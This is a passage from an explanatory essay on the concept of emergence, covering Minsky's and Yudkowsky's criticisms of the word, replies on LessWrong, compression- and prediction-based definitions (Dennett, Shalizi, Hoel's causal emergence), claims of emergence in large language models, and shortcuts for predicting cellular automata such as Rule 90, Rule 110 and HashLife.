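The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had taught Hillis at MIT, made a similar complaint about the words "holistic" and "gestalt" in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In the section *Parts and Wholes*, he suspects that their real function is "to anesthetize a sense of ignorance". People ask reverently what makes a drawing more than its separate lines, or a personality more than a set of traits. Nobody speaks reverently about what makes a wall more than a set of bricks, although the question has the same form. Minsky thinks this is because we can answer the question about the wall. Gravity and the neighbouring bricks hold each brick in place. This seems obvious to adults only because they have forgotten the years they spent as children learning how objects interact.

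The next section, *Holes and Parts*, contains a parody of the opposing view. A character called the Holist argues that no box can hold a mouse. A box is six boards nailed together. A mouse can walk away from any single board, so no board has any "mousetightness", and six times nothing is nothing. When someone asks why mice do stay in boxes, the Holist replies that a good box simulates mousetightness so well that it fools the mouse.

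The true explanation is that each board stops the mouse from leaving in one direction, and the six together block every direction. This meets Woodward's standard, because we can use it to work out what would happen if the box were different. Without the lid, the mouse could escape upwards, and without the left side, it could escape to the left. Containment is emergent in the broad sense, because the box has it and no single board does, but calling it emergent adds nothing to the explanation.

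Minsky expected the mind to lose its mystery once we know how its parts interact, as life already had for biologists. He doubted that the things people call emergent have anything important in common except that nobody understands them yet. The R pentomino is a difficulty for this view, since people know exactly how its cells interact and still can't see why it stops growing when it does. Knowing how a box's boards interact removes the mystery because six boards are few enough to think about at once.

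Minsky accepted that a name can help by focusing attention on a mystery, but he thought it did harm when people mistook the name for a solution.

### Delete the word

The best-known version of the objection is *The Futility of Emergence*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI. He compares emergence to two ideas that seemed to explain a great deal but explained nothing: phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, and vitalism, the belief that living things run on a special force.

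He says that the usual definition of emergence, taken literally, covers everything larger than a quark. Calling a market crash emergent therefore explains no more than saying that it is not a quark.

Yudkowsky objects to the noun "emergence", and to the adjective "emergent", when people use them as a complete answer to the question of why something happens. He accepts the verb if a specific model follows. Someone can say that chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms and then describe the physics of electrons and light, which gives the listener a model to judge. "Arises from" would work equally well in that sentence, but nobody would think that calling chemistry an "arising phenomenon" or an instance of "arisence" explained it.

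He then argues that people who are told intelligence is emergent can make no new predictions about how any mind will behave. The hypothesis has no internal parts they could adjust to see what would change. Yet they feel they have learned something and stop asking, which is why he calls emergence "the junk food of curiosity".

He offers two exercises to show this. The first is to delete the word, so that "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing". He thinks nothing is lost. The second is to replace "emergent" with "magical". He thinks the new sentence fits the same facts as the original.

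The deletion exercise is useful because it counts against the loose use of "emergent" but not the technical one. If someone says that a glider's movement is an emergent product of the rule of Life, deleting "emergent" loses very little. But if someone calls the end of the R pentomino's growth weakly emergent, in Bedau's sense, deleting "weakly emergent" also removes the claim that only simulation gives the answer.

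### What the word rules out

Many readers disagreed with Yudkowsky in the discussion below his essay, and the most common reply was that "emergent" describes a type of explanation. On this view, calling a behaviour emergent means that it comes from many parts responding to each other, without a central controller or designer. People once wrongly thought that the queen ran the beehive. Someone who assumes that an orderly society must have a commander, or that a price rise must result from a conspiracy, could be making the same mistake.

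One reader gave the example of a traffic jam, which might be caused by a ten-car pile-up that has closed five of six lanes, or just by each driver braking a little harder than the one in front. If the jam is emergent, meaning that it has the second cause, a driver who reaches the front will find an open road, and the police will have no wreck to clear. So the word can support predictions, at least sometimes.

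However, these predictions are about what will be missing. The police can infer from them that there is no wreck to look for, but not how dense traffic must be before a jam forms, or whether a lower speed limit would prevent it. Answering those questions requires a model of how drivers brake. "Nobody is in charge" would also convey the same information with less risk of confusion, because "emergent" does not reliably mean this. For example, a clock's timekeeping is emergent in the broad sense, even though a clockmaker designed all of it.

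Yudkowsky challenged his readers to say what emergence isn't. One had offered ferromagnetism (the permanent magnetism of iron) and superconductivity as perfect examples of emergence. Yudkowsky replied that the absence of either is emergent too, and that this was the problem. Another reader objected that nothing new appears when non-magnetic pieces make up a non-magnetic lump.

The physics of iron mostly supports the objection, although it complicates the reason. Each iron atom is a tiny magnet. Above about 770°C the atoms jostle so much that they point in all directions, and their magnetism cancels out. Treating the atoms as nearly independent and adding them up gives that result. Below 770°C neighbouring atoms keep each other aligned, so whole regions of the metal point the same way, which no sum over independent atoms would give. "Emergent" is a reasonable word for the difference between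 a whole that is roughly the sum of its parts and one that isn't. But Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions still apply. Anyone using the word has to specify the property, because "not superconducting" could also mean that a metal conducts in the ordinary way, which takes many atoms as well. And the account of neighbours keeping each other aligned, rather than the word "emergent", explains the magnet and why heating destroys it.

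Other readers said that hardly any scientist makes the mistake Yudkowsky was attacking. They used "emergent" as a description and had never taken it for an explanation. In his essay, Yudkowsky does not name anyone who makes the mistake, which weakens his argument about how people commonly use the word. Years later, one of his defenders searched the web for "the power of emergence" and quickly found an interview in which Steven Johnson, the author of a popular book on the subject, called emergence magical. But Johnson immediately went on to describe ants that follow simple rules without knowing what the colony needs, so he probably meant only that the result is astonishing.

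A page of search results can't show how common it is to mistake the word "emergence" for an explanation, but the serious defenders of emergence do not make this mistake. Alexander denied that emergence had an explanation, Bedau warned people not to expect too much from simulations, and Epstein refused to count anything as explained until someone had grown it in a model. Yudkowsky's criticism applies to people who borrow the word from writers like these but offer no model.

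### Emergent and recursive

The most direct reply to the deletion exercise came about ten years after the essay, from a member of the discussion site LessWrong who writes as DragonGod. In *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, also titled *The Reality of Emergence*, DragonGod compares "emergent" with "recursive", a programmer's word for a procedure that applies itself to smaller versions of the same problem. Quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list, is recursive. It picks one item, puts everything smaller on one side and larger on the other, then sorts each side the same way.

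DragonGod thinks that the word "emergent" narrows the search for an explanation of consciousness, as "recursive" narrows the search for quicksort. A programmer learns more from "Quicksort is a recursive algorithm" than from "Quicksort is an algorithm", and much more than from "Quicksort is a magical algorithm". Nobody could write quicksort from the word "recursive" alone, but someone searching for it would know to ignore every method that isn't recursive. Calling consciousness emergent means that the brain is conscious, that no neuron is conscious to any degree, and that consciousness comes from how neurons interact. This could be false, since we might discover that neurons are slightly conscious. A hive mind whose members were each conscious would have consciousness that isn't emergent. Mass isn't emergent either, because elementary particles have it, so DragonGod also rejects Yudkowsky's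 claim that the definition covers everything above the quark.

The comparison does show that a word can be informative without being a full explanation. But a programmer who hears that quicksort is recursive learns something about how it works, and knows to ask how it divides the problem and when it stops dividing. Someone who hears that consciousness is emergent learns mainly not to look for it in single neurons, and few people were looking there. Nor does anyone know how to test a neuron for consciousness, so the prediction that single neurons lack it is falsifiable only in principle.

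The definition also counts trivial properties as emergent. The commenter gjm pointed out that a human brain weighs more than a kilogram and no neuron does, so weighing more than a kilogram is an emergent property of brains. So is a laptop's ability to run Windows. People who want to exclude such cases usually add that an emergent property must be radically new or different in kind, but then they have to explain what that means. Another commenter suggested calling a property emergent only if it makes no sense to ask whether the parts have it. But it does make sense to ask whether a neuron is conscious, since DragonGod predicted that the answer is no, so consciousness would fail this test. In reply, gjm said the test might make size emergent, because there is no single agreed way to measure the size of an electron.

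Yudkowsky had complained in 2009 that people kept telling him emergence had a useful meaning, and that "it's a different meaning every time". He was answering the programmer Eric Raymond, who held that intelligence is emergent because it cannot be explained in terms of neurons and groups of neurons alone. DragonGod maintained that this was the same as the definition in *The Reality of Emergence*, but Minsky's box shows that the two differ. No board contains a mouse to any degree, so containment is emergent by DragonGod's definition. Yet the boards and how they fit together explain containment completely, so it is not emergent by Raymond's. DragonGod's definition depends on which things have a property, while Raymond's depends on what an explanation has to mention. If two defenders of the word can disagree this much while one of them is sure that they agree, a listener is unlikely to know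 which meaning a speaker has in mind.

Some readers answered that people also define intelligence in different ways, yet nobody proposes to give up that word. They are right that disagreement about a definition does not make a concept useless. But because definitions of "emergent" differ, speakers should say which sense they intend, and they can often then do without the word.

In 2025 another LessWrong writer tried to defend the word by narrowing its meaning. In this proposal, an emergent system builds up order where most processes break it down, and we understand it better through the larger pattern it fits than through its parts. The heat and noise of traffic don't qualify, but eyes do, because they have evolved separately more than 20 times, from different cells, and all do the same job. Another example is a slime mould searching for food, which grows a network of tubes that can closely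 resemble the Tokyo railway map, though the two share only the problem of connecting scattered places efficiently. The writer adds that emergence moves in cycles, in which some friction disturbs a stable system, the system settles into a new balance, and the result becomes the base for something else. Roads, for example, let cities get food from far away.

The comparison between the slime mould and the railway is a good one, but the problem they share explains the similarity. Anyone who expects the veins of a leaf to form an efficient network too is reasoning from the need to move water using few resources, and could do so without having heard of emergence. One reader also objected that giving an old name to a better idea does not answer criticism of the old idea. The writer replied that sloppy use by some people is no reason to abandon a term that others could use well. Both points seem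 right. A clearer definition is worth having, but it does not improve the explanation of someone who has already called intelligence emergent without meaning anything so definite.

### What is left for the word to do

Saying that a flock turns as one because flocking is emergent does not explain the turn, because scattering would have been just as emergent. But the word can also be used to say several useful things.

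The speaker could have said that flocking emerges from the three rules that Reynolds gave the boids. The rules are the explanation, and "emerges from" introduces them. Anyone can then remove a rule and see how the flock changes. Or the speaker could have meant that the flock has no leader. An observer could check this by taking away any one bird, which should leave the rest flying much as before, but the absence of a leader does not explain how the birds flock without one.

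The word can also be useful for rebutting a bad argument. Some people reason that a computer could never understand Chinese because none of its logic gates does, just as the Holist reasoned about boards and mice. One can reply that understanding might be emergent, since a whole can have abilities its parts lack. That is a fair reply, but it gives no reason to think that any particular computer does understand Chinese.

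Another use of the word, which Minsky allowed, is as a name for something that still needs explaining. Langton's ant, named after Christopher Langton, is a good candidate. The ant walks on an endless grid of squares that all start white. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, changes the square's colour, and steps forward. For a few hundred steps it makes simple, often symmetrical patterns, and then for thousands of steps its patterns are irregular. After about 10,000 steps it begins to repeat a cycle of 104 steps that carries it off diagonally, leaving a regular track called a highway. As far as is known, it has built a highway from every starting pattern anyone has tried, but nobody has proved that it always will. One of Yudkowsky's readers would call the highway emergent, meaning that the rules are fully known but give no idea of why it appears. This is an honest use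 of the word, as long as everyone remembers that it describes a gap in our understanding.

Bedau does more than admit a gap when he claims that only a simulation can predict the behaviour. Another reader suggested almost the opposite, that perhaps people call a phenomenon emergent when a simple model of the whole works even though it leaves out nearly everything about the parts. Engineers, for example, can predict very well how water will flow by treating it as a continuous fluid, although it consists of molecules. Anyone who uses the word this way has to produce the simple model, and its predictions may fail.

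## Emergence as the discovery of a simpler description that still predicts

A cubic centimetre of water contains more than 10²² molecules. In classical physics, a full description takes six numbers for each of them, three for where it is and three for how it is moving. Nobody needs those numbers to work out how fast water will run through a pipe. When the flow is slow and smooth and the pipe is long and round, the volume that comes out each second is

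Q = πr⁴ΔP / (8μL)

where r is the pipe's radius, L its length, ΔP the difference in pressure between its ends, and μ the viscosity, which measures how strongly the liquid resists flowing. Doubling the radius lets through sixteen times as much water. The molecules affect the answer only through μ, and people can measure μ without knowing that water has molecules.

On the third view, a system's behaviour is emergent when a short description like this one predicts it without the details of the parts. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, take the basic feature of emergence to be a large-scale theory that predicts accurately from much less data than the microscopic description contains. Replacing many detailed variables with a few summary ones is called coarse-graining. A claim that some coarse-graining works can be wrong, and experiments can show where it fails. The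 pipe formula, for example, fails when the flow turns turbulent and in pores a few molecules wide.

### Patterns worth betting on

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asked when a pattern is really there and not only in the observer's mind. His example is a set of pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Every row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes five black bars. Random noise then changes some of the dots, a few in one picture and many in another.

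The crudest way to send someone a picture is to list all the dots, which takes 900 bits. The alternative is to describe the bars and then list the exceptions. If noise has flipped a fraction p of the dots, the best possible code for the exceptions needs on average about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

With 1 per cent noise that comes to 73 bits, with 10 per cent to 422, and with 25 per cent to 730. With 50 per cent it is 900, so mentioning the bars saves nothing and the pattern has gone. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Giving a picture a short name, such as "F", doesn't count, because the naming system would have to cover every possible picture, and then the names would be as long as the lists.

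Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on the next dot using the bars alone and allows for many mistakes. Brown has found order in what Jones treats as noise, and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown tells Jones that the simpler pattern is a mere appearance. Jones answers that it is much quicker to use and that he is making money with it: "If it were an illusion, I'd be broke." Dennett sides with neither. Which pattern to use depends on how much effort a person can spare and how costly mistakes are, but whether a pattern beats chance does not depend on anyone's preferences.

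A simpler description can greatly reduce the computation needed to predict a system. Since Life can run any program, some arrangement of its cells would play chess against itself. A self-copying universal computer in Life would need around ten trillion cells and would look like a hazy glow from far enough away to see all of it. Someone who guessed that such a haze was playing chess could predict a good deal of its future by working out White's best move. The prediction might fail if the program played badly or stray debris broke the machine, but the alternative is to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

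This description predicts very well, but it is little help to a builder. A person who knew only that the haze played chess could not repair it, because the description leaves out the gliders that carry its signals.

### Keeping noise out

Bedau calls a behaviour weakly emergent if only simulation can derive it. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain objects that this definition can count patternless noise as emergent along with a glider gun. For example, a cellular automaton might go from one random state to another through a series of random states. Berenstain therefore also requires the large-scale state to be compressible, meaning that some description shorter than the cell-by-cell list reproduces it exactly. The R pentomino meets this condition because at tick 1,103 its 116 live cells form only 25 objects, nearly all of them common ones such as blocks, blinkers and gliders. A list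 of the objects and their positions is enough to redraw the board.

The amendment has the right aim, but it excludes much less than it seems to, because any saving at all satisfies it. Berenstain illustrates compression with a patterned grid of 144 cells, 28 of them black, and says that naming the black cells would take 29 bits. That is too few, since picking out one cell among 144 takes about seven bits. A good code needs roughly 100 bits, which is still fewer than the 144 needed to record every cell separately. But it would also need fewer than 144 if the 28 black cells were scattered at random, because a mostly white grid is compressible wherever the black cells fall. Life boards are usually mostly empty, so the amendment would still admit a good deal of noise.

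A second gap is that a disorderly-looking board can still have a very short description, such as "Run the rule on the R pentomino for 500 ticks." Dennett similarly notes that a few lines of program specify the whole series of "random" numbers a computer produces. So in a system with simple rules and no outside interference, the amendment can exclude only disorder that was there at the start.

These cases lack a description that helps anyone predict what happens next. Berenstain does include a similar requirement, taken from the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, that a real pattern must extend to cases nobody has observed. Many curves fit a share's past prices, but an analyst wants one that will also fit future prices. This requirement seems to contribute more than compressibility does. It also makes the third view easier to confirm than to refute. Someone can show that a system has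 a simpler description by producing one, but no general procedure finds the shortest description of a thing, so a failed search doesn't prove that none exists.

### Prediction per bit

Shalizi proposed a measure of how much a description helps. *Properties of Persistent Mutual Information and Emergence* (2012) restates the definition from Shalizi's 2001 thesis, and Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, apply it to a gas. The method begins by treating two histories of a system as equivalent if they lead to the same forecast. To predict as well as possible, a forecaster needs to know only which group of equivalent histories the system belongs to. If it takes C bits on average to specify the group, and knowing the group provides E bits of information about the future, then

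efficiency of prediction = E / C

Summary variables emerge from more detailed ones if they are a coarse-graining of them and have a higher efficiency.

Shalizi and Moore consider a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, in which only the total energy fluctuates. Specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits. Over a millisecond, it gains 4.4 bits of uncertainty, which leaves 28.9 bits useful for prediction and an efficiency of 0.87. Specifying the state of all the atoms takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and about half of those are useless for predicting that state even a nanosecond later, so the efficiency is 0.5. The atomic forecast is also easier, because it covers only a millionth of the time. Over a full millisecond, its efficiency would be close to zero.

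Shalizi and Moore reject the view, held by some physicists, that variables like these are records of our ignorance about the atoms. On that view, they argue, an ice cube would melt when somebody became ignorant enough about it. In their account, people choose which quantities to predict, and the physics determines which variables predict them best. Thermodynamics and fluid dynamics can both be right about the same gas because one predicts quantities such as its total energy and the other predicts quantities such as its density near a window. Hempel and Oppenheim had also made emergence relative to a choice of parts and properties, but here, once the choice is made, one can calculate whether the coarse-grained description predicts more efficiently than the detailed one. Some coarse-grainings predict less efficiently, which the physicist James Crutchfield calls "submergence".

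A highly efficient summary isn't always useful. Suppose someone looks at a pendulum only at the ends of its swing. It alternates between left and right, so one bit specifies its current position and determines the whole future sequence. The efficiency is therefore 1, the maximum. That bit is enough to tell the time, but it doesn't help predict when the rod will break. By this measure, a clock's timekeeping is also emergent, even though there is nothing mysterious about it.

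### Four states or two

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) that a coarse-grained description can be more informative about causes than the detailed one, even though a compressed description can at best preserve what was in the original. A thermostat shows the claim's appeal. If it reads 20°C, the room's temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of molecules was not, since countless other arrangements would have produced the same reading.

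Hoel's measure, effective information, is the amount that setting a system's present state tells us about its next state. Put a system with n states into each of them equally often, and record what follows. Then

EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / qⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that state i leads to state j, and qⱼ is the average of that probability over all the starting states.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD*, give an example with four states. A, B and C move at random among themselves, and D stays put:

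```
          next
now     A     B     C     D
 A     1/3   1/3   1/3    0
 B     1/3   1/3   1/3    0
 C     1/3   1/3   1/3    0
 D      0     0     0     1
```

Each column averages 1/4. Starting from A, B or C therefore gives log₂((1/3) / (1/4)), or about 0.415 bits. Starting from D gives log₂(1 / (1/4)), which is 2 bits. The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4, or about 0.81 bits.

Grouping A, B and C into a single state leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself, and the effective information is exactly 1 bit. This coarser description scores 0.19 bits higher than the detailed one, and Hoel calls a gain of this kind causal emergence. The detailed description scores lower because it separates A from B, although the difference has no effect on what happens next. With seven wandering states instead of three, the detailed description scores only about half a bit. Its score falls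 towards zero as the number of wandering states grows, while the two-state description still scores 1 bit.

Critics object to the instruction to use every state equally often. In the four-state description, a quarter of the trials start in D. After the grouping, half of them do. If the share is kept the same in both descriptions, the gain disappears:

| Share of trials starting in D | Four states | Two states |
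|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| One half | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel's gain of 0.19 bits comes from comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one. It results from a change of experiment, and the grouping alone adds nothing. The defence of this comparison is that scientists do experiment this way, which is true. Someone testing a light switch tries "up" and "down" equally often, without counting how many arrangements of atoms correspond to each. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, found nothing in one of Hoel's essays that an orthodox reductionist would reject. Hoel replied in The Intrinsic Perspective's *a primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory. A reductionist can accept every number in the table, at least in this example.

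Zhang and colleagues also point out two problems with choosing a grouping. More than one may get the highest score, and the highest-scoring one may be inconsistent, meaning that grouping the states and then running the system gives a different result from running it and then grouping them. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes later work that also requires the grouped states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy. Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing a grouping by calculating the transition table's singular values, which indicate how many independent distinctions the table carries forward. For the table above, these values are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so it carries forward two distinctions, however the states are grouped.

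According to *Emergence* (2025), a review, Klein and colleagues applied effective information to protein networks from more than 1,800 species and generally found larger gains in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. The doubts about the measure also apply to this result.

### Hoel's revised theory

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) accepts that the original theory should not have depended on the uniform distribution and was wrong to pick out only one scale. The new version starts from sufficiency (how reliably a cause brings about its effect) and necessity (how rarely the effect happens without that cause). In their information-theoretic form, the two combine into a score between 0 and 1. When every state is equally likely, the score is the effective information divided by log₂ n, the number of bits needed to name one of n states. The four-state description scores 0.81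 / 2, or 0.41, and the two-state description scores 1.

The new score detects cases of emergence that the old measure missed. Suppose a system has eight states in two groups of four, and it moves at random among the states within its current group. The effective information is 1 bit both before and after the states are grouped, so by the old measure there is no emergence. The new score rises from one third to 1.

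Hoel says that emergence no longer depends on the uniform distribution, and the four-state example supports him, since the score still rises from 0.5 to 1 if half the trials start in D in both descriptions. But both descriptions give the same one bit of information about the next state. The score rises only because the coarser description needs one bit to name a state, while the finer one needs two. The revised measure therefore measures economy, much like Shalizi and Moore's efficiency. Economy is well worth measuring, but saying that a description is more economical is a weaker claim than saying that the larger scale has extra causal power.

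Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extend the theory to every possible grouping of a system's states. Five states can be grouped in 52 ways, and eight in 4,140. They credit a grouping only with the amount by which its score exceeds the best score among the finer groupings it could be built from. One of their systems has a source state, two states that alternate, and two states where it can end up. Only five of its 52 groupings add anything, and the one that adds most separates the source, the cycle and the end states, as a person would. In some systems most of the credit goes to fine groupings, in others to coarse ones.

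Jansma and Hoel also design systems in which only one of 877 groupings adds anything. They build them from loops, in which the system moves from each state to the next with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it is. Grouping part of a loop simplifies nothing, but grouping all of it produces a single state that always leads to itself. This gives them precise control over the measure, but the resulting description is not very informative, because its perfect prediction is only that the system will still be somewhere in the loop. The systems are also small, with at most 40 states, and Jansma and Hoel assume that every probability is known in advance, although nobody knows these probabilities for a flock or a brain.

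### Asking for evidence from inside a language model

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, apply the third view to large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. AI researchers have called these models' abilities emergent because they improved suddenly as the models grew, because nobody had trained the models for them, or because the models seemed to have formed an internal picture of the world. Krakauer and colleagues think the word should mean at least that some coarse-grained variables give a compressed description which still predicts. Fluids meet that standard without any sudden change. They add that the term usually applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

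- **Scaling.** Adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new organisation that has a short description.
- **Criticality.** The system changes abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and its new organisation allows a new description.
- **Compression.** The system itself uses compressed representations and works better because of them.
- **Novel bases.** The system finds a small "alphabet" of elements in which to encode regularities.
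- **Generalisation.** Abilities that came from one task also work on different ones.

This list combines two ideas, and a system can satisfy one without the other. Scaling and criticality concern how simply a scientist can describe the system, while compression and novel bases concern what the system has inside it. Water can be described simply even though it contains no compressed model of anything. A neural network might also behave so regularly that a few variables predict it, yet contain no simple model of its own. The phrase "at least some" also doesn't specify how many conditions are enough.

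Krakauer and colleagues then separate two sources of complex structure. In what they call knowledge-out systems, the structure arises from many simple parts following simple rules. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and nothing selected the crystal for that property. Knowledge-in systems, such as brains, economies and language models, take in structure from a complex environment by learning or evolving. Training adjusts a language model's parameters one by one, so the order in its behaviour may simply be what training put there. Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence, and Krakauer and colleagues give flocking as an example, but a claim of emergence in such a system has to specify both the local mechanism and the large-scale property rather than rely on outward behaviour alone.

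Most claims of emergence in language models rest on outward behaviour. In one well-known case, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Krakauer and colleagues answer that an ordinary program may also do nothing useful until someone writes its last loop, and nobody would call its sudden success emergent. They also doubt the comparison with freezing, because temperature is a single quantity, whereas a model's "scale" stands for vast numbers of interdependent parameters and words. Some jumps may disappear under a smoother way of scoring, and some abilities may depend on memorised examples. The more of the world text already describes, the less surprising it is when a model learns about the world from text. In the extreme case, a model could match every detail of its data without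 forming any summary.

Krakauer and colleagues find evidence from inside networks more promising. Researchers trained OthelloGPT, a small model, only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues count this as a possible case of emergence, but they note that another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and they consider the evidence that the model relied on the representation weak. They do accept one result from a different type of network, in which performance improved at the same time as the network reorganised the features it had learned. Harder tasks and higher scores would not meet their standard without evidence of what had changed inside the network.

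They also argue that even emergent capabilities would not amount to emergent intelligence, which they define as doing more with less. A calculator beats people at arithmetic but cannot carry an idea from one field to another by analogy. By their definition, a model that solved many very hard problems by brute force would still not count as intelligent. As of 2025, they considered emergent intelligence unproven in language models.

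### Where this view agrees with the other two

People who hold the third view can grant Anderson's point that knowing the laws is not enough. Someone still has to find the right summary, often by watching the system. Around 1840, Gotthilf Hagen and Jean Poiseuille found by measurement how flow through a pipe depends on its width, long before anyone could have simulated the molecules. Defenders of this view can also grant that some systems may have no useful summary and that running them is then the only way to find out what they will do.

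But they would not call those systems emergent. Bedau counts a behaviour as emergent only if there is no shortcut to predicting it, whereas this view requires a shortcut. A lone glider is therefore emergent on this view but not on Bedau's, while the R pentomino's long disorderly growth is emergent only on Bedau's. Berenstain tries to keep both requirements by defining an emergent outcome as one that is simple to describe but can be derived only by simulation.

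On the third view, the critics are right that the word "emergent" explains nothing by itself. Yudkowsky could delete it from any sentence about water in pipes and lose nothing, provided the formula stayed. The formula also gives some of the guidance that Hillis wanted, since an engineer can use it to see that making a pipe slightly wider increases the flow more than making it slightly shorter. But this view conflicts with Minsky's suspicion that emergent things have only our ignorance in common, because it counts the flow of water as emergent on the grounds that people found a simple way to understand it.

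## Whether prediction really requires simulation

Whether a system fits Bedau's definition or the third view depends on whether it has a shortcut. The 256 cellular automata that Wolfram studied in the 1980s are a good place to look for one. Each is a single row of black or white cells, and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible arrangements, and a rule sets the next colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255 by reading each rule's eight results as a binary number.

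### One operation in place of a million

In Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black, and turns white otherwise. Its own colour makes no difference. With 1 for black and 0 for white, each new cell is the exclusive-or (⊕) of its two neighbours:

aₙ(t + 1) = aₙ₋₁(t) ⊕ aₙ₊₁(t)

Here are four steps from a single black cell (O):

```
step 0    . . . . O . . . .
step 1    . . . O . O . . .
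step 2    . . O . . . O . .
step 3    . O . O . O . O .
step 4    O . . . . . . . O
```

After two steps, the one black cell has become two, each two places from where it started. After four steps there are again two, each four places away. The algebra shows why. Two steps of the rule give

aₙ(t + 2) = aₙ₋₂(t) ⊕ aₙ(t) ⊕ aₙ(t) ⊕ aₙ₊₂(t) = aₙ₋₂(t) ⊕ aₙ₊₂(t)

because anything combined with itself by exclusive-or is 0. So two steps of Rule 90 are the same as one step with neighbours twice as far away. The same argument applies to the two-step rule, then to the four-step rule, and after ten doublings it gives

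aₙ(1024) = aₙ₋₁₀₂₄(0) ⊕ aₙ₊₁₀₂₄(0)

Finding that one cell by running the rule would take 2,047 cell updates at the first step, 2,045 at the second, and so on down to one, for a total of 1,048,576. The formula takes a single operation. It takes more work for other step numbers. Step 1,025 needs four starting cells, and step 1,023, the worst case in this range, needs 1,024, which is still about a thousandth of the work of running the rule.

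A rule's output can look unpredictable even when there is a shortcut for predicting it. Wolfram sorted the 256 rules by eye into four classes, according to whether their rows usually become uniform, repeat, look random, or mix order with disorder. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi 2022), a philosopher's critique of arguments from irreducibility, gives Rule 90 as an example of the random-looking class, and from a random starting row it does look unpredictable. Wolfram expected most rules in the two disorderly classes to be irreducible, which allows for exceptions like Rule 90, but nobody could have identified it as an exception by watching it run.

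### A rule that can run any program

Rule 110 gives the same answer as Rule 90 for five of the eight arrangements. A black cell turns white only if both its neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black only if its right-hand neighbour is black. No cancelling trick is known for Rule 110. Small patterns move across a regular background and change when they collide, and Matthew Cook proved that with a suitable starting row these collisions can carry out any computation. Rule 110 is therefore universal, like Life, and no general method can predict its behaviour substantially faster than running it.

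Cook's construction ran exponentially slower than the computers it simulated, so a fast way to predict Rule 110 would have implied little about ordinary computing. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a construction that avoids most of the slowdown and used it to prove that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, meaning it is as hard to speed up with parallel machines as any problem a single computer can solve in a reasonable time. If many processors could predict t steps of Rule 110 in a time that grew only as a power of the logarithm of t, all those other problems could be sped up in the same way, which most computer scientists doubt. Rule 90 is easy by comparison. A cell at step 1,023 depends on 1,024 starting cells, and enough processors could combine these in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds.

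As with Life, these theorems concern the hardest starting cases, and most random starting rows may be easier. The result on parallel machines also depends on a conjecture, and it rules out only enormous speedups. A program that ran Rule 110 a thousand times faster than the obvious one would not contradict it. Tabatabaei Ghomi adds that although Turing's theorem rules out a single procedure for every case, scientists could still have many procedures that each work for a broad range of cases.

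### Skipping ahead in Life

Bill Gosper's HashLife, published in 1984, saves an enormous amount of computation in some cases, without any special knowledge of the pattern. In Life, effects spread at most one cell per tick. The 4-by-4 square at the centre of an 8-by-8 square lies two cells from the edge, so the 64 cells determine what the centre will look like two ticks later, whatever surrounds them. HashLife computes this result once, stores it, and looks it up whenever the same 8-by-8 arrangement appears again, at any place or time.

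The program builds larger squares out of smaller ones. It uses stored results for 8-by-8 squares to work out the centre of a 16-by-16 square four ticks ahead. Doubling the width of the square doubles the number of ticks, so a square 4,096 cells wide lets the program jump 1,024 ticks ahead. The glider gun produces the same arrangements again and again, so after a while the program mostly looks up stored results. Programs of this kind can compute such patterns trillions of ticks ahead. When a pattern is disorderly, fewer squares recur, and storing them can take more work than it saves.

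HashLife users can benefit from a glider gun's regularity without recognising the gun first. But HashLife outputs only the later board, so users have to look at the pattern themselves to find a short description of what the gun does.

### Asking for less than every cell

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld point out that anyone who despairs of predicting irreducible systems "assumes that infinite precision is required", while physicists usually want only a summary. Israeli and Goldenfeld set out to find summaries of the 256 rules.

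Their method cuts the row into blocks of N cells and gives each possible block a single colour. The summary works if a simpler rule can predict those colours. To test this, take any starting row x and compare two routes. One runs the detailed rule A for N steps and then summarises the result. The other summarises x at once and runs the simpler rule B for one step. If S stands for summarising, the two must agree exactly, for every x:

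S(Aᴺ(x)) = B(S(x))

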